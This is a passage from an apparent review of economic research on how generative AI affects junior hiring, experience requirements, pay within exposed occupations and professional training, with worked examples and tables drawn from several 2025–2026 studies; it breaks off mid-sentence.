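An occupation's exposure to AI doesn't show whether an employer uses it, so Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms. The May 2026 version uses the LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one person to build generative AI into its own work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. They classed workers as junior if they held entry-level or junior posts, whatever their age.

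From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted generative AI and at other firms. It began to fall at adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm also showed a relative fall of about 9% in junior employment. Within adopting firms, junior employment fell by roughly 7% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed.

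Firms that adopted generative AI hired four fewer juniors per quarter than expected, and about one fewer junior quit or was let go. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as about 80%, measured against an average of five junior hires per quarter. But five seems to be the average for all firms. Adopters are about five times as large as other firms and hired roughly 15 juniors per quarter, so their junior hiring probably fell by closer to 25%.

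Junior employment also started to fall surprisingly early, within months of ChatGPT's release and before most adopters had advertised for anyone to install AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms expected AI to take over junior work and hired fewer juniors to avoid layoffs later. If those firms expected too much of AI, some of the lost hiring could return.

They also measured each firm from the date of its own first AI advertisement. Junior employment was flat for the two years before the advertisement, began to fall about six months after it and was 8% lower after two years. This timing is what one would expect if adoption caused the fall, and it is hard to reconcile with firms cutting back early because of their expectations. Firms that first advertised in 2024 count as adopters throughout the main comparison, so if they had also cut back in early 2023, their junior employment should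 have been falling before they advertised.

### Three effects on demand for juniors

In experiments, AI often helps beginners most, yet firms that adopt it employ fewer of them. Hosseini and Lichtinger explain this by splitting the change in demand for juniors into the displacement effect, the productivity effect on the tasks juniors keep, and reallocation, which is the work juniors gain when AI enables them to do tasks that used to need a senior.

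Suppose an office has ten tasks that each take 100 hours a week. Juniors do the six simplest and seniors do the other four. AI takes over the two simplest tasks and cuts the juniors' remaining tasks to 80 hours each. It also lets juniors take over one of the seniors' tasks, which they can do in 100 hours.

| | Change in juniors' hours | Juniors' hours | Seniors' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | | 600 | 400 |
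| Displacement | −200 | 400 | 400 |
| Productivity effect | −80 | 320 | 400 |
| Reallocation | +100 | 420 | 300 |

Reallocation spreads the loss across juniors and seniors. With it, juniors' hours fall by 30% and seniors' by 25%, whereas without it juniors lose 47% of their hours and seniors lose none. An experiment that gives everyone a fixed set of tasks can detect only the productivity effect.

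The example holds the office's output fixed, as the model does. Juniors would regain their 600 hours if clients ordered 43% more work. In the model, the productivity effect reduces demand for juniors as long as the firm can't easily replace one kind of task with more of another. An audit firm, for example, can't make up for missing bank confirmations by matching more invoices.

Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to identify the tasks in 355,000 job advertisements from 1,000 firms. After ChatGPT's release, firms that adopted generative AI removed tasks exposed to it from junior advertisements more than other firms did, though the result for juniors on their own is only marginally significant. Senior advertisements showed no such change, and tasks that used to appear mainly in them did not move into junior ones. The evidence therefore gives some support to displacement and none to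 reallocation. It doesn't show whether the tasks that disappeared were the easy ones.

### A coding tool and the dates of contract reviews

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and hiring at early adopters might have changed differently from hiring at other firms even without it, so comparing the two groups can be misleading. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code and answers programmers' questions about it. In a simple comparison of adopters with other firms before and after late 2022, adopters' technical hiring fell by about 10%, but their technical workforce grew by about 7%. Both results reflected a hiring boom at the adopters in 2021.

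To avoid this problem, they used the dates of contract reviews. All 5,414 firms in the study already paid for GitHub's platform, where programmers store and check code. Each firm reviewed its contract on a regular schedule, set before the business version of Copilot came out in January 2023. Adding Copilot at a review was easier because the lawyers, security staff and buyers were already involved. Some firms therefore adopted it earlier than others for a reason that had little to do with their hiring plans.

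A year after its review, a firm was 19.3 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still waiting for one. It was also hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers, or 0.079 less on a logarithmic scale. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the whole difference must come from the extra 19.3% of firms that adopted it:

0.079 / 0.193 = 0.41

A drop of 0.41 on that scale means that monthly hiring at those firms fell by about 34%. The same calculation with quarterly data gives 29%, the study's main figure.

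The division also increases the uncertainty. The 7.6% fall is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the 29% estimate runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. The evidence that hiring fell after reviews is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much Copilot itself reduced it. Raymond and Dillon detected no change in the number of people leaving.

Estimated by the same method, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. The estimated fall for experienced software engineers was about 15%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Firms also became more selective about the experienced engineers they hired. In the second half of the year after a review, these hires had finished their first degree 1.3 years earlier on average than those at firms still waiting for one, and the share with a postgraduate degree was 4.7 percentage points higher.

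### Why neither rank nor coding alone predicts the fall

Copilot did not reduce hiring for every junior technical job, or for every job with a lot of coding. Raymond and Dillon used a language model to estimate, from job descriptions written by LinkedIn users, how much of each job consisted of writing, testing, explaining and fixing code. The average was 47% for software engineers and 7% for systems engineers. They then split eight technical roles into a code-heavy half and a less code-heavy half.

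The next table shows how firms' hiring had changed a year after a contract review, compared with firms still waiting for one. The figures are derived from the published estimates and cover all firms that had a review, whether or not they adopted Copilot.

| | Code-heavy roles | Less code-heavy roles |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | −10% | +8% |
| Experienced | 0% | −5% |

Junior hiring fell in one half and rose in the other, so the average for juniors was close to that for experienced workers. The difference between the two junior figures is highly significant. Looking only at how much coding a role involves also hides the pattern, because the steady hiring of experienced programmers dilutes the fall among junior ones. An exposure score for a whole occupation would miss this pattern.

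Raymond and Dillon think the reason is how coding fits into each job. A junior programmer often writes a small, well-defined piece of code that someone else can check separately. An experienced programmer also writes code, but has to decide how the parts of a system fit together and take responsibility for the result. Garicano and colleagues would call the first job a weak bundle and the second a strong one. Juniors write somewhat more code than experienced people in the same role, but the pattern remained when the researchers measured coding separately for each group.

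Firms kept hiring experienced engineers, but the work those engineers do may have changed. They could be using Copilot to write code they once gave to juniors, or using the time it saves them to check its output. Either change would support demand for experienced engineers while leaving less work for juniors.

### Higher requirements for junior posts

A firm can also shut out beginners by asking for more experience. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) examined American job advertisements for software developers. It classed an advertisement as junior if it asked for up to three years of experience and as senior if it asked for four or more. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior advertisements fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones. The fall was larger than in other computing occupations, and mechanical engineering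 had no similar change.

The average experience required of software developers rose from 5.30 to 5.64 years within a year. Nearly all of the increase came from firms asking for more experience under the same job titles, such as "software engineer". This overlaps with the fall in junior advertisements, because a post that used to ask for three years and now asks for four is counted as senior instead of junior.

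Junior openings fell even among those that required AI skills. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior advertisements listing AI or machine learning skills fell from 1,915 to 1,029, or 46%. (The paper gives 86%, apparently because it divides the fall by the later number.) The equivalent senior advertisements fell by only 9%. The remaining junior advertisements emphasised problem solving and attention to detail more than expected from earlier trends. Westby and colleagues also report a large shift towards communication skills, but that result relies on extending a downward trend to zero.

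Employers also tend to raise their requirements when applicants are plentiful, according to earlier research cited in the paper. Software hiring was slowing after its post-pandemic boom, so firms could probably find experienced people for jobs that beginners used to get. Comparing software with mechanical engineering doesn't rule out this explanation, because mechanical engineering didn't go through the same boom and slump.

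### Interest rates and the technology slump

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google responded to the payroll study by blaming interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that rates are worth examining. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and technical hiring at the firms in the Copilot study started to fall that same month, ten months before the tool's business launch. When borrowing costs more, firms may put off expansion, and cancelling a graduate intake is one of the easiest ways to do that.

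Adjusting for how strongly each occupation's employment usually responds to interest rates barely changed the payroll study's results. Occupations exposed to AI were, if anything, less sensitive to rates than others, partly because construction is very sensitive and not very exposed. The gap also kept growing after rates had peaked. But the sensitivity measure is based on pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 rate rises on office jobs.

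Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that later adopted generative AI did not cut junior jobs more than other firms after unexpected interest-rate changes between 2015 and 2021. This makes it less likely that rising rates explain the recent decline in junior jobs at adopters, though rates rose much more gently in the period they tested than they did from 2022.

The contract reviews offer the best test of whether interest rates explain the result. Every firm faced the same rates in a given month, but the reviews took place at different times. Rates could therefore explain the result only if firms with early reviews were more sensitive to them. Those firms were larger, but letting hiring trends vary with firm size and sector hardly changed the estimates.

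The end of the technology boom is a related explanation. The payroll results are similar when computer occupations or technology firms are excluded. Hosseini and Lichtinger's result held when they compared juniors with seniors after removing trends specific to each industry. In the Copilot study, reviews held before the tool came out had no effect on technical hiring, so the reviews themselves did not lead to budget cuts.

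Interest rates and overhiring may still have mattered. Technical hiring at the firms in the Copilot study fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, and Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of that fall to Copilot. The low figure applies the average effect of a contract review to every firm. The high figure assumes that all adopters reacted as strongly as those that adopted because of a review, and it still leaves about half of the fall to other causes.

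### Remote work

Remote work is harder to rule out. Beginners may learn less and be harder to supervise when a team works from home, so a firm that goes remote has reason to prefer people who need less help. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for working from home.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce this with payroll data, following Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could. AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements. The two teams also defined juniors differently, one by the rank of the job and the other by age. It will be hard to say which result is the better guide until someone applies both definitions to the same workers.

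The firm comparison by Hosseini and Lichtinger is more vulnerable to this objection. It uses the same supplier's classification of junior jobs as Lambert and Schindler, and earlier research suggests that firms with more remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm removes any effect that remote work has equally on both, but not any additional effect on juniors.

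The Copilot study largely avoids the problem, because there is no obvious reason a firm's contract date would affect how many of its staff work from home.

### Education and a slow job market

Education affects the payroll results more than interest rates or remote work do. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged growth in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. It covers firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues could follow back to 2018.

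| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the one above it is significant only at the 10% level. This may be because something else went wrong for graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at the formal knowledge that degrees provide, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. These explanations are hard to separate with this data because at most 35% of workers in each of the least exposed occupations have a degree.

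A general slowdown in hiring can also hurt the young, even without AI. Suppose a firm has 100 young workers and 100 older ones, and each year 50 of the young and ten of the older workers leave and are replaced. If the firm cuts hiring in both groups by 20% and the same numbers leave, it will have 90 young workers and 98 older ones after a year. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blames this kind of "low-hire, low-fire" market for beginners' difficulties, according to Fortune.

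A general slowdown explains a gap between young and old workers better than a gap between young workers in more and less exposed jobs. It could explain part of the second gap if exposed jobs depend more on new graduates, who start work at about 22. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't need a degree, which counts against that explanation. A general slowdown also can't easily explain the results of the other two studies, since both compare firms in the same period.

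Frank and colleagues (2026) documented that exposed jobs had also begun to lose ground before ChatGPT came out. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones during the early pandemic, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by late 2022, and the remaining 17 or so took relative employment well below where it started. A simple return to normal can't explain that further fall, but a longer decline with some other cause might.

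### Studies that find little or no effect

Some researchers find no clear difference between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite two analyses of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, that found no systematic gap. They also cite Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, which linked surveys of workers' AI use to employment records and found no effect on earnings or hours, even though workers had adopted AI quickly. In Sweden, by contrast, Lodefalk and colleagues (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers.

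The monthly American survey includes few people of any one age and occupation, so it could easily miss a fall in employment among young workers. A larger census survey is a better check, and it raises doubts about the size of the payroll result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the two sources for 2022 to 2024.

| Gap in young workers' employment growth, most exposed fifth minus least exposed fifth | Payroll data | Census survey |
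|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the disagreement between the two sources. The payroll sample also has few small employers and includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout, so young people who would once have joined those firms could instead be working at new or smaller ones. The 19% shortfall therefore probably overstates what has happened to young workers nationwide, but the two sources' results are close for the industries that employ most auditors, lawyers and financial advisors.

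### From software to clerks, assistants, advisors and auditors

Those industries also employ many programmers, so even this agreement doesn't show what has happened to trainee auditors or advisors. The best causal evidence comes from software, which is an unusually favourable case for AI because programmers can often find out within minutes whether code works. Mistakes in accounts and retirement plans take much longer to surface, so firms have more reason to keep a person involved.

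Of the four job families, clerks fit the payroll data best. The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers also appears in occupations that people can't do from home, where the exposed jobs include bookkeeping and auditing clerks, file clerks, receptionists and bank tellers. Experience may protect clerks less than it protects professionals. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, the gap extends to workers up to age 30. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report these results for groups of occupations, and some of those jobs, such as bank teller, were already disappearing before generative AI.

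For the other families, the Copilot study suggests looking at how easily someone can hand over and check each piece of a junior's work. An audit associate who matches invoices to payments and a legal assistant who summarises documents are in much the same position as a junior programmer with a small piece of code to write. The work is harder to separate from the people involved when an associate questions a client's staff or a trainee advisor finds out what a couple wants from retirement. If the comparison holds, firms will cut some junior posts in each family and keep others, and a count of all juniors could hide the change, as it did among engineers.

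Raymond and Dillon found that hiring of accountants did not fall after contract reviews. They included accountants to check that firms had not frozen all recruitment. Copilot is a tool for programmers, so this result can't show what happens when a firm buys AI for its accountants.

Their data also end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly completed lines of code and answered questions. AI agents can now carry out whole programming tasks, which could extend the fall in hiring to more experienced engineers. In accounting, AI has only recently been tried on work as large as a month's accounts, so any similar effect on junior accountants would have started later.

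## Whose pay rises and whose falls within an exposed occupation?

Two people with the same job title can be good at different parts of the job, so the same AI tool can raise one person's pay and cut the other's, which the occupation's average pay doesn't show. Since 2022, pay in American office jobs with high exposure to AI has fallen relative to pay in other office jobs, mainly for new hires and junior staff. One large study also found that pay differed between jobs where AI can do the hard tasks and jobs where it can do the easy ones, as Autor and Thompson predict.

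### Two assistants with different strengths

Autor and Thompson rank workers on a single scale of expertise. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, instead give each worker a separate skill level for each task. When a machine takes over one task, workers spread the freed time across their other tasks in proportion to the time each already takes. For example, if a job is 20% record-keeping, 40% client work, 10% scheduling and 30% drafting, automating the record-keeping makes it 50% client work, 12.5% scheduling and 37.5% drafting.

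Suppose two legal assistants each spend half their time on documents and half with clients. The table shows their skill at each task, measured by what they would earn per hour doing only that task. Pay for the whole job is the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product).

| | Skill with documents | Skill with clients | Hourly pay before AI | Hourly pay after AI takes over the documents |
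|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document specialist | $32 | $18 | $24 | $18 |
| Client specialist | $18 | $32 | $24 | $32 |

Both assistants earned $24, and any exposure score for the occupation would treat them alike. But the document specialist's pay drops by 25%, while the client specialist's rises by a third. In general:

change in log pay = m + a × (r − s)

Here a is the share of working time that the automated task used to take, s is the worker's skill at that task, and r is the worker's time-weighted average skill at the remaining tasks. Both skills are on a logarithmic scale. The term m combines the displacement and productivity effects. It is the same for everyone in the occupation and is zero in the example.

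Greater exposure means a higher a, which magnifies the difference between r and s. Colleagues' pay can therefore move further apart, but whether a worker's pay rises or falls depends on their own strengths.

### Why the occupation's average can mislead

People tend to choose jobs that suit them, so a job with a lot of document work attracts people who are good with documents. Suppose an office employs three legal assistants who specialize in documents and one who specializes in clients. After AI takes over the documents, the three document specialists leave for other jobs that pay $20 an hour. They are replaced by three people whose client work is worth $30 an hour. These new hires used to earn $22 elsewhere because they were too slow with documents to do well as legal assistants.

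| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay in the office | $24.00 | $30.50 | +27% |
| Average pay of the four original assistants, wherever they now work | $24.00 | $23.00 | −4% |
| Average pay of the three newcomers, wherever they worked before | $22.00 | $30.00 | +36% |

Most of the rise in the assistants' average pay at the office is a composition effect, caused by a change in who holds the jobs, so the average alone is a misleading measure of how the assistants fared. The newcomers are better off, however.

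To estimate how skills vary between people, Freund and Mann used a survey that followed the jobs and pay of 6,033 Americans from 1979 to 2018. They explain the method with software engineers, who write code, and economists, who write both code and prose. If someone has done both jobs, their pay as an engineer shows how well they code, and their pay as an economist then shows how well they write. Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 tasks from O*NET into 38 types and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each type.

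They then projected what would happen if AI took over all the processing and analysis of records. In this projection, average pay rose most in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks, but greater exposure lowered the average pay of people who already held those jobs. Workers who were good with records mostly left and lost money, while those good at customer service or coordination stayed and gained. People who had avoided the job because of its record-keeping gained most.

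The model probably overstates how many people switch occupations. Only 18% of workers in the model stay in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63% in the survey. If more document specialists stay in the occupation than the model predicts, their losses will show up in its average pay.

Averages may be a worse guide to how AI affects workers than to how industrial robots did. Freund and Mann estimate that people differ much more in how well they process records than in how well they do physical work. Most workers therefore lose a similar amount of useful skill when robots take over lifting, while some lose a great deal and others very little when AI takes over processing records.

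### What if similar jobs change too?

The first version of the model assumes that the price of each occupation's output doesn't depend on how much workers produce. In conference slides for a revised version, Freund and Mann (2026) let prices adjust. They also assume that AI takes over part of many tasks, in line with published exposure ratings, whereas the first version automates one task completely.

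In the new projection, moderate exposure raises pay on average because people can concentrate on what they do best, but high exposure lowers it because machines take over what many people in those jobs do best. People who stay in highly exposed occupations have the largest gains and the largest losses, whereas in the first version the main losers were people who left their occupations.

Some workers whose pay falls stay in the occupation because AI has also reduced pay in the other jobs they could do. In the example, the document specialists could leave for jobs that paid $20. If AI also reduced the pay in those jobs to $17, they would do better to stay for $18.

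In the revised projection, the return to social skills rises and the return to analytical skills falls. Low earners gain slightly more than high earners because analytical skill is more common among high earners. The pay of a financial advisor who is better at explaining plans than preparing them would therefore tend to rise relative to that of a colleague with the opposite strengths, even if the two are equally senior.

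### Automation, augmentation and simplification

Freund and Mann consider only automation. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) also consider augmentation and simplification in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. Simplification reduces the skill a task requires, so it helps less skilled workers most. The next table compares all three changes for a novice and an expert bookkeeper, assuming the novice starts out half as fast at every part of the work.

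| | Novice's accounts per day | Expert's accounts per day | Expert's output divided by novice's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Augmentation: both work 50% faster | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Automation: software does half the work on each account | 8 | 16 | 2.0 |
| Simplification: the work needs less skill | 7 | 9 | 1.3 |

Only simplification narrows the gap. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, simplification also lets people enter jobs that used to require more skill, so some of the occupations that grow most are also those where relative pay falls most. Autor and Thompson find a similar pattern in occupations that lose their expert tasks, but with simplification people still do those tasks.

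Althoff and Reichardt project the effects of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. In the moderate scenario, average pay rises by 28%, mostly because of automation and augmentation, and the 90–10 ratio falls by 24%, mostly because of simplification. This ratio is the pay of someone who earns more than 90% of workers divided by the pay of someone who earns more than only 10%. If these two people earn $75 and $15 an hour, the ratio is 5, and a 24% fall would reduce it to 3.8.

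These projections rest on some strong assumptions:

- Everyone uses AI.
- Firms automate every task that AI can do, because AI always does it more cheaply than a person.
- Employers compete for workers and pay them the full value of what they produce.
- Language models can judge how far AI will augment, automate or simplify each task. Althoff and Reichardt found that the ratings broadly agreed with experts' assessments and with experiments on productivity.

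Nearly all of the projected rise in average pay depends on the first assumption, that people can adopt AI without cost. Less skilled workers have been slower to take up AI, so Althoff and Reichardt also ran the moderate scenario with an adoption cost that is highest for those workers. The 90–10 ratio still fell, by 15%, but average pay rose by only 0.3%.

Whether pay gaps narrow is also uncertain. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's simulation, the gaps between occupations widened overall because of productivity gains, whereas Althoff and Reichardt find that augmentation and automation hardly affect relative pay.

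Althoff and Reichardt's finding about automation seems to conflict with Freund and Mann's large individual gains and losses. One likely reason is that Althoff and Reichardt give each worker five broad skills, whereas Freund and Mann allow for 38 types of task. Someone with strong verbal skills can probably move from one kind of writing to another without losing much, so a model with few skills will miss some of the difference between a document specialist and a client specialist. Automation could also cause large gains and losses among colleagues without much changing the gap between high and low earners.

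Office workers fare worse than the average suggests. Employment falls a lot in administrative occupations such as financial clerk, and verbal skills lose more value than mathematical or manual ones. Gains vary most among older workers, because only some of them have skills that are still in demand.

### Pay in exposed jobs since 2022

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares pay in jobs with high AI exposure (the 90th percentile) and low exposure (the 10th percentile), before and after ChatGPT's release. It covers American industries that rely on office work, such as finance, information and professional services.

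| Measure of pay | Change in more exposed jobs relative to less exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| Median hourly pay of everyone in the job, official survey, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay in job advertisements, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay of new hires, 2026 | −10.8% |

More exposed workers did not necessarily take a pay cut. If pay in the less exposed jobs rose by 6% after inflation, for example, a relative fall of 4.9% would still leave the more exposed workers with a rise of nearly 1%.

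The figures for advertised and starting pay come from comparing jobs within the same firm in the same year, so problems that affect a whole firm, such as higher borrowing costs, can't explain them. The results also held when Azar and colleagues adjusted for how often employers advertise each occupation as remote work.

The figure for starting pay needs more caution than the other two because Revelio, which supplied the data, estimates each new hire's pay rather than observing it. The estimates draw on job advertisements, websites where people report their salaries, visa applications and a household survey, and take account of details such as job title, location and rank. Some of the fall could therefore reflect a change in the kinds of jobs firms fill. The fall in advertised pay doesn't depend on these estimates.

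Juniors lost the most. By 2026, pay was about 7.5% lower in the more exposed junior jobs and 3.2% lower in mid-level ones, while the estimate for senior jobs was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Juniors over 40 also fell behind, but at mid-level the losses were mostly among younger workers.

Oddly, the fall for all new hires (10.8%) is larger than the fall at any one rank. That can happen if employers in exposed occupations start filling a larger share of posts at low ranks. Suppose a firm hires five juniors at $20 an hour and five seniors at $40, for an average of $30. If it later hires six juniors at $19 and four seniors at $40, the average drops by 8.7%, although juniors' pay has fallen by only 5% and seniors' pay hasn't changed. But other studies find that firms have cut junior hiring, which would push the average up. The gap may instead come from how Azar and colleagues grouped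 and weighted the jobs.

### Why did pay fall if employment did not?

Azar and colleagues found no detectable change in employment in the official survey. This doesn't quite match Autor and Thompson's prediction that jobs losing their expert tasks will have lower pay and more workers. It doesn't match a simple fall in demand either, since that would reduce both pay and employment.

Employers could have wanted fewer workers at the same time as more people qualified for the job. In the invented town at the start, 100 clerks earned $20 an hour. If employers wanted 40 fewer clerks at every wage while another 40 people became qualified, pay would drop to $12 and employment would stay at 100.

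Another possibility is that employers have gained bargaining power. After ChatGPT's release, the share of workers who moved straight to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points more in the more exposed jobs than in the less exposed ones, a difference equal to almost 30% of the earlier share. The share who left and stayed out of work did not detectably change. People in exposed jobs seem to be staying in them because they have fewer other offers.

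Highly exposed workers have also become less likely to leave over pay. Across the whole sample, a 1% cut in pay raises the rate at which people leave by about 2.3%. Azar and colleagues found that this sensitivity fell a lot among highly exposed workers and hardly changed among others, so firms can now hold down pay in exposed jobs and lose fewer workers than before.

Both models of individual pay assume that competition forces employers to pay people what their work is worth. But the client specialist in the example gets $32 an hour only if another firm would offer it. If few firms are hiring, the employer may keep paying $24.

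### Experts and non-experts in Germany

The German data follow individual workers, so changes in who holds a job distort the results less. Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt (2025), in *AI in Demand*, combined job advertisements from 2017 to 2023 with official employment records. They calculated the share of advertisements that listed AI skills in each occupation and local area, then tested whether workers' earnings changed as that share grew.

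Local firms might seek AI skills because business is good, which would raise earnings anyway. To limit this problem, Storm and colleagues predicted local demand for AI skills from trends elsewhere in the country.

The study found no clear effect on average earnings. But when the share of AI advertisements doubled, earnings rose by 0.65%, or about €403 a year, for workers in the most complex jobs, whom the German classification of occupations calls experts. Other workers' earnings fell by up to 0.3%. Experts make up only 16% of full-time workers, which helps explain why average earnings hardly changed.

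Experts in accounting, controlling and auditing were among those who gained more. The gains looked weaker in jobs that consist mostly of analysis, such as software development, where AI seems to replace some of that analysis. Auditors may be partly protected because they combine analysis with other work, although the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

The gap was wider between low and high earners. A doubling of AI advertisements reduced earnings by 3.9% in the lowest-paid tenth of workers and raised them by up to 2.5% in higher-paid groups. The lowest-paid tenth also worked eight fewer days a year. Eight days is at least 2.2% of a year's work, so if the earnings are annual totals, more than half of the loss could come from working fewer days rather than from lower daily pay.

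Storm and colleagues base their prediction that experts will gain partly on Autor and Thompson, but their results test that theory only indirectly, because the German study measures how complex a worker's job is, not which of its tasks AI took over. Most of the data predate ChatGPT, so the study is mainly about older kinds of AI.

### Does it matter which tasks are exposed?

Klein Teeselink and Carey studied hundreds of millions of job advertisements from 39 countries. After ChatGPT's release, the number of advertisements in occupations with many exposed tasks fell by 6.1% on average, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Pay rose where AI could do the less skilled tasks and fell where it could do the more specialised ones. Their example of the first case is a human resources specialist, who can concentrate on difficult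 staff problems when AI does the paperwork. Junior software engineers are an example of the second.

Klein Teeselink explains in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that the study compares jobs with the same number of exposed tasks but different levels of expertise needed for those tasks. The difference in pay therefore supports the idea that the kind of task exposed affects pay, as well as the number.

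The difference seems small so far. Steele and Cruz describe it as "slightly higher wages" over two and a half years for jobs whose less skilled tasks are exposed. Klein Teeselink calls this early evidence.

Higher advertised pay also doesn't mean that anyone got a raise. Suppose a firm used to advertise for an accounts assistant at $22 an hour. After AI takes over the data entry, the firm advertises under the same title for someone who can resolve disputes with suppliers, at $25. The theory predicts this increase, but the firm's current assistant may still earn $22. Advertisements are also a poor measure of employment, so the study is a much better test of the prediction about pay than of the one about jobs.

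The 6.1% fall may be partly due to firms' caution about hiring. Advertisements fell further in countries where the law makes it harder to dismiss people, as one would expect if firms were unsure how many staff they would need. Klein Teeselink suggests a similar explanation for the findings of a separate UK study, in which hiring and pay fell in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Those falls were concentrated in high-paid occupations and industries.

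That result can be consistent with the German gains for experts, because a highly paid occupation also has junior staff. If banks offer trainee analysts lower salaries, pay falls in a highly paid occupation even if its most expert workers are doing well. The British study also measures what AI could do in each job, while the German one measures demand for people with AI skills.

### How the findings fit together

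The studies differ in whose pay they measure and in what they compare.

| Evidence | Whose pay | What differs between the jobs or workers | Direct test of the expertise prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, official survey | Everyone in the job | Average exposure | No |
| Azar and colleagues, starting pay | New hires | Average exposure | No |
| Storm and colleagues | The same workers over time | Local demand for AI skills and complexity of the job | No |
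| Klein Teeselink and Carey | Whoever fills the advertised job | Whether the exposed tasks need more or less expertise | Yes, for pay |

Average pay across exposed jobs can fall even if pay in some of them rises. Suppose 70% of exposed workers hold jobs in which AI can do the expert tasks, and their pay falls by 8.5%. The other 30% hold jobs in which AI can do the simple tasks, and their pay rises by 3.5%. The average change is −4.9%, the same as in the official American survey. These shares are invented, but they show how Azar and colleagues and Klein Teeselink and Carey could both be right.

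Starting pay may have fallen by more than median pay because firms can offer new hires less without cutting anyone's current salary. If 45% of a firm's staff joined after 2022 and earn 10.8% less than they otherwise would, while everyone else's pay is unaffected, average pay is about 4.9% lower. The longer-serving staff might then lose pay only if they tried to change jobs.

The American payroll study weakens this explanation. Most workers aged 22 to 25 are fairly recent hires, so lower starting pay should also appear in their payroll records, but the study found hardly any difference in base pay between young workers in more and less exposed occupations. The study covers all industries, whereas Azar and colleagues looked only at office-based ones, which may explain some of the disagreement. Revelio's estimates may also overstate how far starting pay has fallen.

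Payroll records could settle what happened to new hires, but they aren't enough to test Freund and Mann's prediction. Researchers would also need to know what each person was good at before the AI arrived, and they can't tell from a job title or salary whether a legal assistant was better with documents or with clients.

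## If junior work disappears, where will senior experts come from?

Most senior auditors, lawyers and advisors developed their judgement in junior jobs. If firms hire fewer juniors, the supply of experts will eventually shrink unless people can learn faster or another way. In theory, professional training can survive AI as long as a fully trained person remains worth much more than AI alone. A shortage would not show up in the data yet, because becoming an audit partner takes a decade or more.

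### How juniors pay for their training

Professional skills are useful to many employers, so a firm that trains an accountant may lose the accountant to a rival. The economist Gary Becker argued that firms therefore won't pay for this kind of training. Few trainees can afford to pay for it themselves, and firms have little reason to trust a promise to pay later because trainees can leave once they know the job.

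Trainees give their employers work rather than money in exchange for training. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, describe the best contract for the employer as one in which the apprentice earns little or nothing and works harder than is efficient. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano gives the example of a law firm that can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews, which covers the associate's salary while they learn.

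If AI reviews the contracts, associates have less to offer in return for training. The law professor Nik Guggenberger points out in Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) that they also lose the material they train on. A firm could give them old contracts to practise on, but no client would pay for the practice.

### When does training still pay?

Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, model a junior who has no money and can leave at any time. The senior passes on knowledge slowly to keep the junior working for longer. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), AI raises the floor, which is how much a junior must know before their work is worth anything, and can also raise the ceiling, which is how much a fully trained person can produce.

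Garicano and Rayo call the relation between the two the expertise leverage ratio:

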